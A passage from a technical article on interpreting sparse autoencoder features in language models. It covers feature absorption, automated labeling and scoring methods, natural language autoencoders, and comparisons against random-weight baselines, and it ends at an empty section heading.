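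The results also depend on the SAE. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, both Gemma Scope and the BatchTopK SAE have a feature for "al", as in "et al." Removing that feature lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. The contrast between LlamaScope and the other collections could instead come from the models, because LlamaScope was the only collection used on Llama and DeepSeek and wasn't tested on Gemma.

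### Feature absorption

Token features can also make the labels of other features wrong. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One Gemma Scope feature appears to represent words that start with S and fires on most of them, but it doesn't fire on " short". Another feature, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

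The "short" feature carried the missing information instead, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. Its direction has a small component along "starts with S", about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect was no longer significant when they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before ablating it.

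It happens because the training loss rewards it. Let $\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". Every activation for " short" contains both, so it equals $\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{g}$, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

| | Direction of the "short" feature | "Starts with S" fires at | "Short" fires at | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
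| No absorption | $\mathbf{g}$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Full absorption | $\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{g}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption halves the activity. Chanin and colleagues also prove the result for everything in between. If $\delta$ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the average activity is

$$p_{\text{short}}\,(2-\delta)+p_{\text{other}}$$

where $p_{\text{short}}$ is the frequency of "short" and $p_{\text{other}}$ that of all other words starting with S. The activity falls steadily as $\delta$ rises.

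Their proof uses a penalty on activations alone. The loss used for Claude 3 Sonnet multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, and $\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{g}$ has length $\sqrt{2}$. With that loss, absorption still lowers the penalty on " short", but only from 2 to about 1.41.

In a toy SAE with four features, training recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one feature could occur only with another. A weaker form appeared even when the rarer feature occurred without the other 5% of the time.

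To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise each first letter. They looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the SAE's main features for that letter. Such a word counted as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest ablation effect and pointed slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that were absorbed.

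Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates, and absorption also appeared in SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where several features share the absorbed information or the main feature fires weakly. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to another position.

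A list of activating examples can't reveal absorption. Every example for the "starts with S" feature starts with S, so the label would score well for specificity. Finding the words the feature misses requires a sensitivity test, which checks whether it fires on words that fit the label. If it misses particular words rather than a random selection, the next step is to find out which features fire on them. The Arabic feature didn't fire on "al-", but another feature did. This might be absorption, though nobody has tested it.

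Absorption also complicates counts of token features. The "short" feature appears from its examples to register only a token, but it also carries information the model uses for spelling. A researcher who discarded it as uninteresting would lose part of a more general concept.

### Adding a lookup table for tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm propose giving the SAE the token's identity for free, so that it has less reason to spend features on it. They add one learned vector per vocabulary entry to the decoder:

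$$\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{u}_t+\sum_{i=1}^{F}a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The new term, $\mathbf{u}_t$, is the vector for the current token $t$. Before training, it is a scaled copy of the activation that the token produces on its own. The encoder stays the same, so a researcher needs the table only to reconstruct activations, not to find out which features fire.

On GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table matched the reconstruction of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active features, and reached the same quality 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5% of the features in the SAEs with the table fired on any token given on its own. In Pythia 1.4B, inserting an SAE's reconstruction into layer 12 raised the model's prediction error by 4.5% with the table and 7.6% without it, although these SAEs were trained only briefly.

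Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE each feature came from. They scored complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning) and consistency from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

| SAE | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| res-jb | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard with table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

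The table appears to help, but the authors stress that the sample is small. Their SAEs without the table also scored well below res-jb for complexity, and the improvement over res-jb is only about half a point.

The table is also large, because GPT-2 has 50,257 vocabulary entries, while these SAEs have 12,288 features. A reader of the blog post therefore asked whether an ordinary SAE with as many vectors would do as well. The authors replied that an SAE with 6,144 features and the table beat an ordinary one with 49,152. However, they had trained on only 130 million tokens, and the larger SAE was still improving slightly faster at the end. SAEs with the table also tend to have more features that never fire, between 10% and 50% in layers 5 to 10.

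Nobody has shown that the table prevents absorption. It could remove the need for a separate "short" feature, but $\mathbf{u}_t$ for " short" can include the "starts with S" direction. Reconstruction would then not require the general "starts with S" feature to fire on " short", or on any other word whose vector includes that direction.

### Encoding passages instead of tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, train SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens instead of single-token activations. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs a chunk's average. Their Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which should favour the subject of the text over its exact wording.

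A language model judged 1,000 random features from each of several SAEs trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, including two token-level SAEs for comparison. For each feature, it saw ten examples that strongly activated the feature. It judged that 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features and 17.2% of features from the token-level BatchTopK SAE captured a concept that no surface rule could explain. The sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so this is good evidence of a difference for this model and this judge.

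Wang and colleagues also report a result that looks more dramatic, on features for backtracking, or revising an earlier plan. They chose one such feature from each SAE and tested it on passages that described backtracking without the usual cue words, such as "wait". The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the passages, while the token-level features detected less than 5%.

That comparison favours the chunk-level SAEs by design. The rewritten passages left out words that had activated the token-level features, and a second set deliberately included those words but contained no backtracking. Wang and colleagues built no equivalent test around the words that activate Mean-Chunk features. They defend the design by arguing that people searching for examples of reasoning need to find those without obvious cues. The comparison is a fair test of that use, but it doesn't rule out that chunk-level features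 rely on surface cues of their own.

The label scores have a similar bias. The automated labeler had instructions to describe a topic, style or purpose and not to look for a trigger token, so it could hardly label a feature for the word "told" correctly.

On other tests, the advantage was smaller or absent. One of the token-level SAEs was best at detecting reasoning in the original passages. When Wang and colleagues checked whether scientific papers with similar features belonged to the same field, Mean-Chunk scored 66.6%, BatchTopK 66.7%, and Cross-Chunk 70.6%.

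Averaging makes it hard for a feature to depend on one occurrence of a token, since each token contributes less than 1% of the average over 128 tokens. But a chunk-level feature could still respond to a repeated token, such as "bridge" in an article about bridges. Averaging also leaves far fewer training examples. A billion tokens yielded about five million chunk averages, or 77 for each of the SAE's 65,536 features, so it would be worth checking whether the same features reappear with another seed.

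Chunk-level SAEs are suited to studying what a passage is about. They can't replace token-level SAEs for studying computations at particular tokens, such as counting characters towards a line break, because averaging over a chunk removes information about where in the chunk something happened.

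## Having a language model write the label

A sparse autoencoder can have more features than anyone could read through, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that labeling a million features would cost $160 with the small model GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The labeling model typically works from a few short passages with some tokens marked, and each choice in preparing those passages can change the label.

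### From passages to a label

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted a detector of AI-written text whose decisions people could inspect, so they built one from labelled SAE features. They published their full prompts. Their procedure for each feature was:

1. **Sample.** They sorted documents by the feature's highest activation in each, divided them into groups from weak to strong, and added a group in which the feature never fired. They drew ten documents from across these groups.
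2. **Crop.** They kept about 20 tokens on either side of the strongest activation.
3. **Mark.** They put double angle brackets around every token with an activation above 10% of the feature's maximum.
4. **Prompt.** They gave the passages, grouped by strength, to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and asked for a label of at most 20 words.

Many labelers see only the examples that activate a feature most strongly. When EleutherAI tested this on GPT-2, labels written from those examples were too narrow and scored worse than labels written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths. The test passages also came from the whole range, which favours the second approach, but that is the right test for a label meant to cover everything the feature does.

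Cropping an example can remove the text that made a feature fire, leaving the labeler to explain the activation without seeing what caused it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut examples to ten tokens on either side of the active token and found that many features no longer fired on them.

Giving the labeler more information doesn't necessarily help. EleutherAI tried adding activation strengths, the tokens the feature promotes, and instructions to reason step by step. Scores did not improve significantly, and the labels tended to become vaguer.

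### Fragment, word or passage

A mark shows where a feature fires, but the labeler has to infer whether the feature is responding to the marked fragment, the whole word or the passage. Dugan and colleagues warn in their prompt that "the neuron might only be active on tokens from a tokenized word". They also explain that some neurons respond to a few specific words and others to most of a certain kind of sentence.

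One of their features fires on the slash before the paper number in links to the preprint server arXiv. The marked text is a single character, but the labeler used the surrounding text and wrote "arxiv url path indicators". This label may be too narrow, because the weakest activating passages contain links to two other scientific publishers. Those passages have no marks, probably because the activations fell below the 10% threshold.

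The surrounding text can also mislead the labeler. Dugan and colleagues ran the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs on a corpus containing only peer reviews of scientific papers. One feature received the label "markdown formatting for section breaks headers or newlines in academic reviews". The feature may well respond to the same formatting in other documents, but the words "in academic reviews" fit every passage in the corpus, so neither the labeler nor the later scoring could have shown them to be wrong.

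The number of good labels also depended on the corpus. Across four layers of the same SAEs, 33,624 features had labels that scored above 0.7 on a mixture of news, essays, forum posts and other text, compared with 22,332 on peer reviews.

A label on Neuronpedia includes the labeler's reasoning, so readers can see how it guessed. The feature fires on the token "fact" in "factsheets", "fact-checking" and "factually", but also in "factories" in a piece of JSON data and in "factoextra", the name of a software package. The labeler had a list of the tokens that came next, such as "ories" and "sheets", which was good evidence that the feature responds to a string of letters.

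One of the labeler's drafts, "fact" followed by common word parts, describes that pattern well. Elsewhere the labeler wrote that the feature "relates to the concept of factual information". The feature promotes unrelated tokens from many languages, and the labeler cited even this as a sign that the feature represents the abstract idea of a fact.

A researcher could settle the matter by testing the feature on "factories" and on statements about truth that don't contain "fact". In ordinary prose, " factories" with its leading space is probably a single token, so a detector for the token "fact" would miss it. The word therefore has to appear where the tokenizer splits it, such as right after a quotation mark.

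EleutherAI's pipeline includes a more general check for features that ignore context. It places an activating token among 19 tokens chosen at random and records whether the feature still fires. In a sample of GPT-2 features, a substantial share of those in early layers still fired.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Researchers score a label by giving it to a second language model, the scorer, and testing whether the scorer can use it to predict the feature's behavior. This test has three common versions.

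In **simulation**, the scorer predicts the feature's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. The scores are often low. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL reached 0.8 in the study that introduced the method. EleutherAI estimated that simulation costs $4,700 per million features with GPT-4o mini, compared with $125 for either of the other two tests.

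In **detection**, the scorer reads whole, unmarked passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In **fuzzing**, it reads activating passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place.

EleutherAI's detection test uses 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages on which the feature doesn't fire. A scorer that accepted everything would be right 71% of the time, so the score is the balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight:

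$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{50}+\frac{\text{other passages rejected}}{20}\right)$$

In this hypothetical example with invented counts, a feature fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Of the 50 activating passages, 30 contain "don't stop" and 20 contain "won't stop". None of the random passages contain "stop", and the scorer applies every label perfectly. In the last column, 20 passages that contain "stop" in other phrases, such as "bus stop", replace the random passages.

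| Label | Activating passages accepted | Score with random passages | Score with other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 50 of 50 | 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 30 of 50 | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 50 of 50 | 100% | 100% |

The label "stop" scores as well as the correct one on random passages, because the word is too rare to appear in the 20 passages where the feature is inactive. Its score falls to chance when the passages are harder. The same weakness affects any label that names the right token but omits the necessary context.

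Fuzzing doesn't solve this problem, because a misplaced mark falls on a random token, which is rarely "stop". EleutherAI also found that the scorer recognised almost no misplaced marks.

Dugan and colleagues used a variant of fuzzing in which the scorer sees 50 passages and guesses which activation-strength group each belongs to. The score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true groups. In passages where the feature was inactive, they marked a random token, so the scorer could often recognise those passages from the marked token alone. A label that identified the token but missed the context could therefore still score well.

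Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high simulation score may reflect the scorer's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the label.

### Precision and recall

A label can fail by being too broad or too narrow, and a single score can hide which. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), the label is a prediction of when a neuron or feature will fire. Let $A$ be the inputs on which it fires strongly and $C$ the inputs that fit the label, with $|\cdot|$ the number of inputs in a set. Then

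$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|}\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}$$

Recall is the share of inputs activating the feature that also fit the label. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that also activate the feature. Intersection over union (IoU) is low if either is low. The names can be confusing because the "specificity" Anthropic measured for Claude 3 Sonnet's features corresponds to the label's recall, and the features' "sensitivity" corresponds to the label's precision.

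Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Perhaps the most common way to check a label is to show people strongly activating inputs and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so if a feature responds to pets, the label "animal" will do as well as "pet". Measuring precision would expose that error, but not a label that is too narrow, such as "dog".

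This helps explain the BERT illusion. A label for neuron 221 could fit all ten top sentences from Quora even if most other questions about song lyrics barely activated the neuron. A precision test on Quora would have shown this weak activation, but not the meanings that the neuron seemed to have in other corpora.

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 metrics with two sanity checks. The first randomly removes half of the inputs marked as fitting the correct label, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The second adds inputs to the marked set, which imitates a label that is too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed both checks: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

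AUROC, the metric in Yan and colleagues' sample-size bound, was among those that failed. Suppose that 1% of inputs contain a concept and a neuron fires on exactly those. Removing half of the concept's labels lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5 but AUROC only from 1 to about 0.997, because the neuron doesn't fire on nearly all the inputs without the label. Enough data can make the AUROC estimate precise, but AUROC will still be poor at detecting labels that are too narrow.

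How the test inputs are sampled matters as much as the metric. Correlation passes both checks on an ordinary sample but fails on the mixture of top-activating and random inputs that simulation studies often use.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, because random inputs are a weak test of a label. For the "stop" feature, such a search might find "bus stop". These sentences refuted labels more effectively than random inputs did and exposed biases in existing labelling methods. Ma et al. also improved the labels by letting the labeller describe a feature as several separate components and revise the description step by step. Separate components suit features with more than one meaning, for which a single phrase tends to be too broad.

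### Features that miss matching text

Low precision may mean either that the label is too broad or that the feature is unreliable and misses text very similar to its own examples. Tian and colleagues distinguish these causes by leaving the label out.

In one study, researchers collected 15 activating passages for each feature and had GPT-4.1 mini write ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. When the researchers added an automated label to the prompt, the new texts activated the feature less often. They think the labels were sometimes too general.

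They applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested had high sensitivity, but some with good label scores did not. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

With only ten texts per feature, some low results are due to chance. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 80% and the texts were independent, about 44 would still fire on five or fewer of their ten. Almost none would fire on two or fewer, so chance can't explain the 23 lowest.

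Poor generated text doesn't explain these failures either. Human annotators judged 62 of the texts that failed to activate their features, without knowing which texts had failed. They rated 79% as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

However, people judge what a text means and may not notice how the tokenizer splits it. A generated text can have the right meaning without containing the tokens that activate the feature. When sensitivity is low, it is therefore worth comparing the token IDs of the texts that activated the feature with those of the texts that didn't.

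Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one, could contribute to the decline. Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages any feature that had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, or that often stopped firing when they shortened its examples. Together, these rules removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs, so sensitivity remains largely unmeasured for rare features and those that depend on long contexts.

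### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

Some features can be understood only by their effect on the model's predictions. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia that fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The labeler found no pattern in the passages, but it could identify the feature as one that promotes female pronouns when it had a list of the tokens the feature promotes most, which include " her", " she" and " herself".

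Detection can't score a label about what comes next, because the scorer reads the text before the prediction. The appropriate test is to change the feature's activation and see whether the output changes as the label implies.

The list of promoted tokens comes from the model's weights. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction and $\mathbf{o}_t$ is the output vector of token $t$, the feature's direct effect on that token's logit is approximately proportional to

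$$s_t=\mathbf{o}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$$

This calculation needs no corpus, so it avoids errors from choosing the wrong text. But it describes features in terms of tokens, so the tokenizer can still make the descriptions misleading.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a similar calculation to find features that promote a coherent set of tokens. They required the top ten tokens to have similar spellings and similar vectors, and the effect to be concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of Gemma Scope features passed, though this share depends on the thresholds. One of these features promotes "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". Another promotes "Ex", "ex", "EXC" and "eks", and was classed as "semantic" even though these tokens seem to share only a sound or a spelling. Because the method requires similar spellings, it is likely to admit features for word fragments.

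They then removed 100 of these features per layer, one at a time, and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, the change was larger than when they removed another feature of matching strength. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features. This confirms that the weights predict a feature's effect on the output, but not that the feature represents a concept, because its direction alone could explain the drop, as with the single-token features.

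Output-based labels also work badly in some layers. Llama 3.1 8B has separate input and output vectors for each token. In its early layers, almost no features promoted a coherent set of tokens, but many that didn't still matched a coherent set of input tokens. In the final layer, more than half of the features promoted a coherent set. Labels based on the tokens an early Llama feature promotes may therefore reflect noise.

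### Translating activations directly into text

Newer tools label a feature without using its activating examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's direction into a language model and fine-tunes the model's later layers to write a description of it. The trained tool can label features it has not seen before, including those of separately trained SAEs. Its labels don't depend on which passages someone sampled for the feature, but if its training labels came from activating examples, it could learn to reproduce the errors in those labels.

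Anthropic's natural language autoencoders need neither features nor labels for their main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a written explanation $z$. The other, the reconstructor $R$, turns the explanation back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

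$$\|\mathbf{h}-R(z)\|^2$$

so the explanation has to contain information about the activation. The trained pairs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

The verbalizer may merely restate the input. Before the main training, it learns from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on the tasks they used to measure how informative the explanations are.

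*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the verbalizer does more than restate the prompt, using three fine-tuned versions of the same model that each conceal a different word. The prompt and verbalizer were the same for all three, but the explanations contained three different answers. Restating the prompt can't produce that result, so the verbalizer must sometimes use information that is only in the activation.

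Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar evidence in a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and at the line break the explanation mentioned "rabbit", which the model had not yet written. They edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and changing related words, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activation. When this change was strong enough, it redirected the rhyme about half the time. The explanation was right about the model's plan, but it wrongly described "rabbit" as the final token of the text.

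Such false details are common. In tests on ordinary text, claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. For example, an explanation for a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give them more weight.

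The reconstruction score is a weak check on details, much as a detection score with random passages is a weak check on a broad label. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a public verbalizer for Qwen 2.5 7B and found that the reconstruction depended on as few as 2% of the specific claims. An explanation can therefore score well if its gist is right but its details are made up. Paraphrasing Anthropic's explanations or translating them into French barely reduced the score. This suggests that the two models had not developed a hidden code, but it doesn't show whether the details are true.

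Studies disagree on whether more training makes this worse. In Anthropic's models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased under the standard method, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behavior. They limited the increase in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models by training explanations to distinguish between distributions of possible activations, rather than to reproduce a single activation as the standard method does.

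Dingeto instead changes the model under study, training it so that simple linear probes can read selected facts from its activations. A separate probe then ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, up from 0.82. This method makes the explanations easier to check, but only people who can train the model can use it, and they must choose the facts in advance.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) takes a narrower approach that is easier to test. It ranks candidate phrases, including ones that span several tokens, by how well they match an activation. One check is whether the method recovers known single-token words. Another is to keep the candidates fixed and swap in a different activation. If the ranking stays the same, it depends on the candidates rather than the activation.

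No one appears to have tested whether a natural language autoencoder gives the same explanation when a string is split into different tokens. A researcher could reuse the alternative splits for testing features and compare the explanations at the end of the word. If the explanation changes from the word's meaning to the spelling of its last fragment, the tool has the same problem as a labeler that reads "fact" in "factories".

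## Comparing label scores with those of an untrained model

A high label score means a description predicts where a feature fires. It doesn't mean the model learned the feature, because a network that has learned nothing can also have features that are easy to describe. Researchers therefore run the same method on a null model, such as a network with random weights. If the null model scores as well as the trained one, the trained model may still have learned a great deal, but showing that requires another measurement.

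### Shuffling the weights of a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations to see what the text alone contributes to an SAE's features. Shuffling keeps each matrix's values but destroys the arrangement that training produced.

Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find a convincing description of them.

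They then had Claude label the features and predict their activations. The shuffled model's features got a higher median score than the trained model's. More of them were single-token features, defined here as features whose 20 strongest examples all had the same most active token. Even the weakest activations of these features were on that token, which made them very easy to predict. Among the other features, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as ordinary neurons.

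An average can hide this difference completely, as these invented figures show:

| | Trained model | Shuffled model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of single-token features | 40% | 80% |
| Mean score of single-token features | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean score of other features | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Mean score of all features | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A test based on the output did separate the two models. Claude read each feature's label and judged which tokens the feature would promote, from an equal mix of promoted and random tokens. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, which is chance, for the shuffled one. Shuffling also scrambles the output weights, which more or less guarantees the 50%. The 74% is more informative because the SAE had no access to the features' effects on the output, so it could not have fitted them.

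### Random versions of larger models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

| Version | Layers | Token vectors at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Random layers | Noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
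| Random throughout | The same kind of noise | The same kind of noise |
| Step 0 | The model's weights before training | The same |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of web text. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random features from each SAE and took the fuzzing test, which involves judging whether the right tokens are marked in a passage.

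In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection tests gave similar results, as did SAEs trained on a billion tokens for two of the smaller models. With only 100 features per SAE, small differences could have gone unnoticed. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the gap between two averages would be uncertain by about ±0.04.

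In the 6.9-billion-parameter model with random layers, a feature in layer 24 fired on "tasks". The labeler described it as nouns about "tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished", which reads like a concept, although 24 random layers separated the feature from the input. A feature in layer 28 fired on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". The labeler described it as "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", but the accurate label was just "lat".

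### Why the gap narrows in larger models

Random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Scores rose with size for every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that features become more specific as the SAE grows. They gave each SAE 64 times as many features as the model's activations have dimensions, or about 33,000 features for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so only the larger SAEs had enough features for one per token. A random model's SAE could then consist almost entirely of single-token features, which are easy to label, leaving the trained model little room to score higher.

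Their own checks don't support this explanation well. Scores for the 160-million-parameter model barely changed when they varied the number of features from 16 to 128 times the model's width. In the 1-billion-parameter model, SAEs with only twice as many features as the model has dimensions, and four features active per token, scored about as well as the standard ones.

The width of the model may matter more. Two random vectors with $n$ entries typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.04 in the smallest model and 0.02 in the largest. Random token vectors therefore overlap less in a wide model, and an SAE can separate them more easily. This is also a conjecture, and size can't be the only factor, because the shuffled one-layer transformer was tiny and still had the higher median score. Heap and colleagues say that label scores separated the models effectively in that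 earlier study, which is true of the features that weren't single-token but not of the overall median.

### What still separated the models

The entropy of a feature's activation over tokens, which is low when the feature fires on only a few tokens, did differ between trained and random models. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but was generally lower in the random models and didn't rise in the same way, so the random models' later features were no more complex than their early ones.

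High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, since the noise control had the highest entropy of all. Its features fired on many tokens with no pattern that a label could capture. Heap and colleagues therefore plotted entropy against label score for individual features of the largest model:

- In the noise control, entropy was high and scores were low.
- In the random models, scores fell as entropy rose, so the features with good labels were mostly those tied to a few tokens.
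- In the trained model, some features had both high entropy and a high score. They fired on many different tokens, and one description still fitted them.

Features with high entropy and good labels are the best candidates for something the model learned. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and note that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly. They also calculated entropy only from the examples that activated each feature most strongly, where features tend to look most consistent.

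Tests against an outside standard can also distinguish trained models from untrained ones. *InterPLM* (2024) applied SAEs to a protein language model, whose tokens are mostly single amino acids. When the model's weights were random, the SAEs still found features for individual amino acids, but none for the complex biological concepts the researchers tested. Heap and colleagues cite a similar result for chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They caution that chess differs from language, because a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the data, whereas most concepts in text are. SAEs are designed to find rare features, so they may recover more of the important concepts from a random model in language than in chess.

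### Keeping parts of the sparse autoencoder random

A random model shows what a method finds without learning in the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead kept the language model trained and prevented parts of the SAE from learning. If an SAE scores equally well with random parts, its score can't show that it found the right features. The study compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

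- In the **frozen decoder**, each feature's direction stays at its random starting value, and the encoder learns when to use it.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, the directions can move, but only while their cosine similarity with the starting direction is at least 0.8.
- In the **frozen encoder**, the encoder weights stay random. Training adjusts only the thresholds for firing and the directions used in the reconstruction.

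The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active features per token and three training runs each.

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of a classifier using one feature | Causal-editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

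The classifiers predicted properties such as a text's language or topic, and guessing would score 0.50. In causal editing, the researchers copy feature values from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there.

Fully trained SAEs usually did better than the random baselines in the paper's statistical tests, although the paper concludes that the baselines match them. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for the classifiers and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The random SAEs still did surprisingly well.

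Some of the closest results come from a test with little ability to separate good SAEs from bad ones. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance, and its classifier performed at chance. It still scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The score averages how well an edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that does nothing would get about 0.5.

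### Which baseline tests a label

For label scores, the near-match comes from the soft-frozen decoder. In the BatchTopK SAEs its features averaged 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, where chance is 0.50. This baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of

$$\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$$

along any direction perpendicular to it. A feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept it was unrelated to at the start, whereas two random directions in this model typically have about 0.02. The paper calculates that an arbitrary concept has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction, but this rules out only close alignment.

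The study also tried a minimum similarity of 0.95, which limits the component to 0.31. Causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and classifier accuracy from 0.66 to 0.64. The directions therefore need to move only a little to reach similar scores, which supports the paper's criticism of these two measures.

Labels, by contrast, describe when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines still train the encoder, so only the frozen encoder is a strict null model for a label. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Even so, each SAE in this experiment has 73,728 features, so 30% would be about 22,000 high-scoring labels for random firing patterns. A few well-labelled examples picked from that many features are weak evidence that training the SAE accomplished anything.

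### A test with known features

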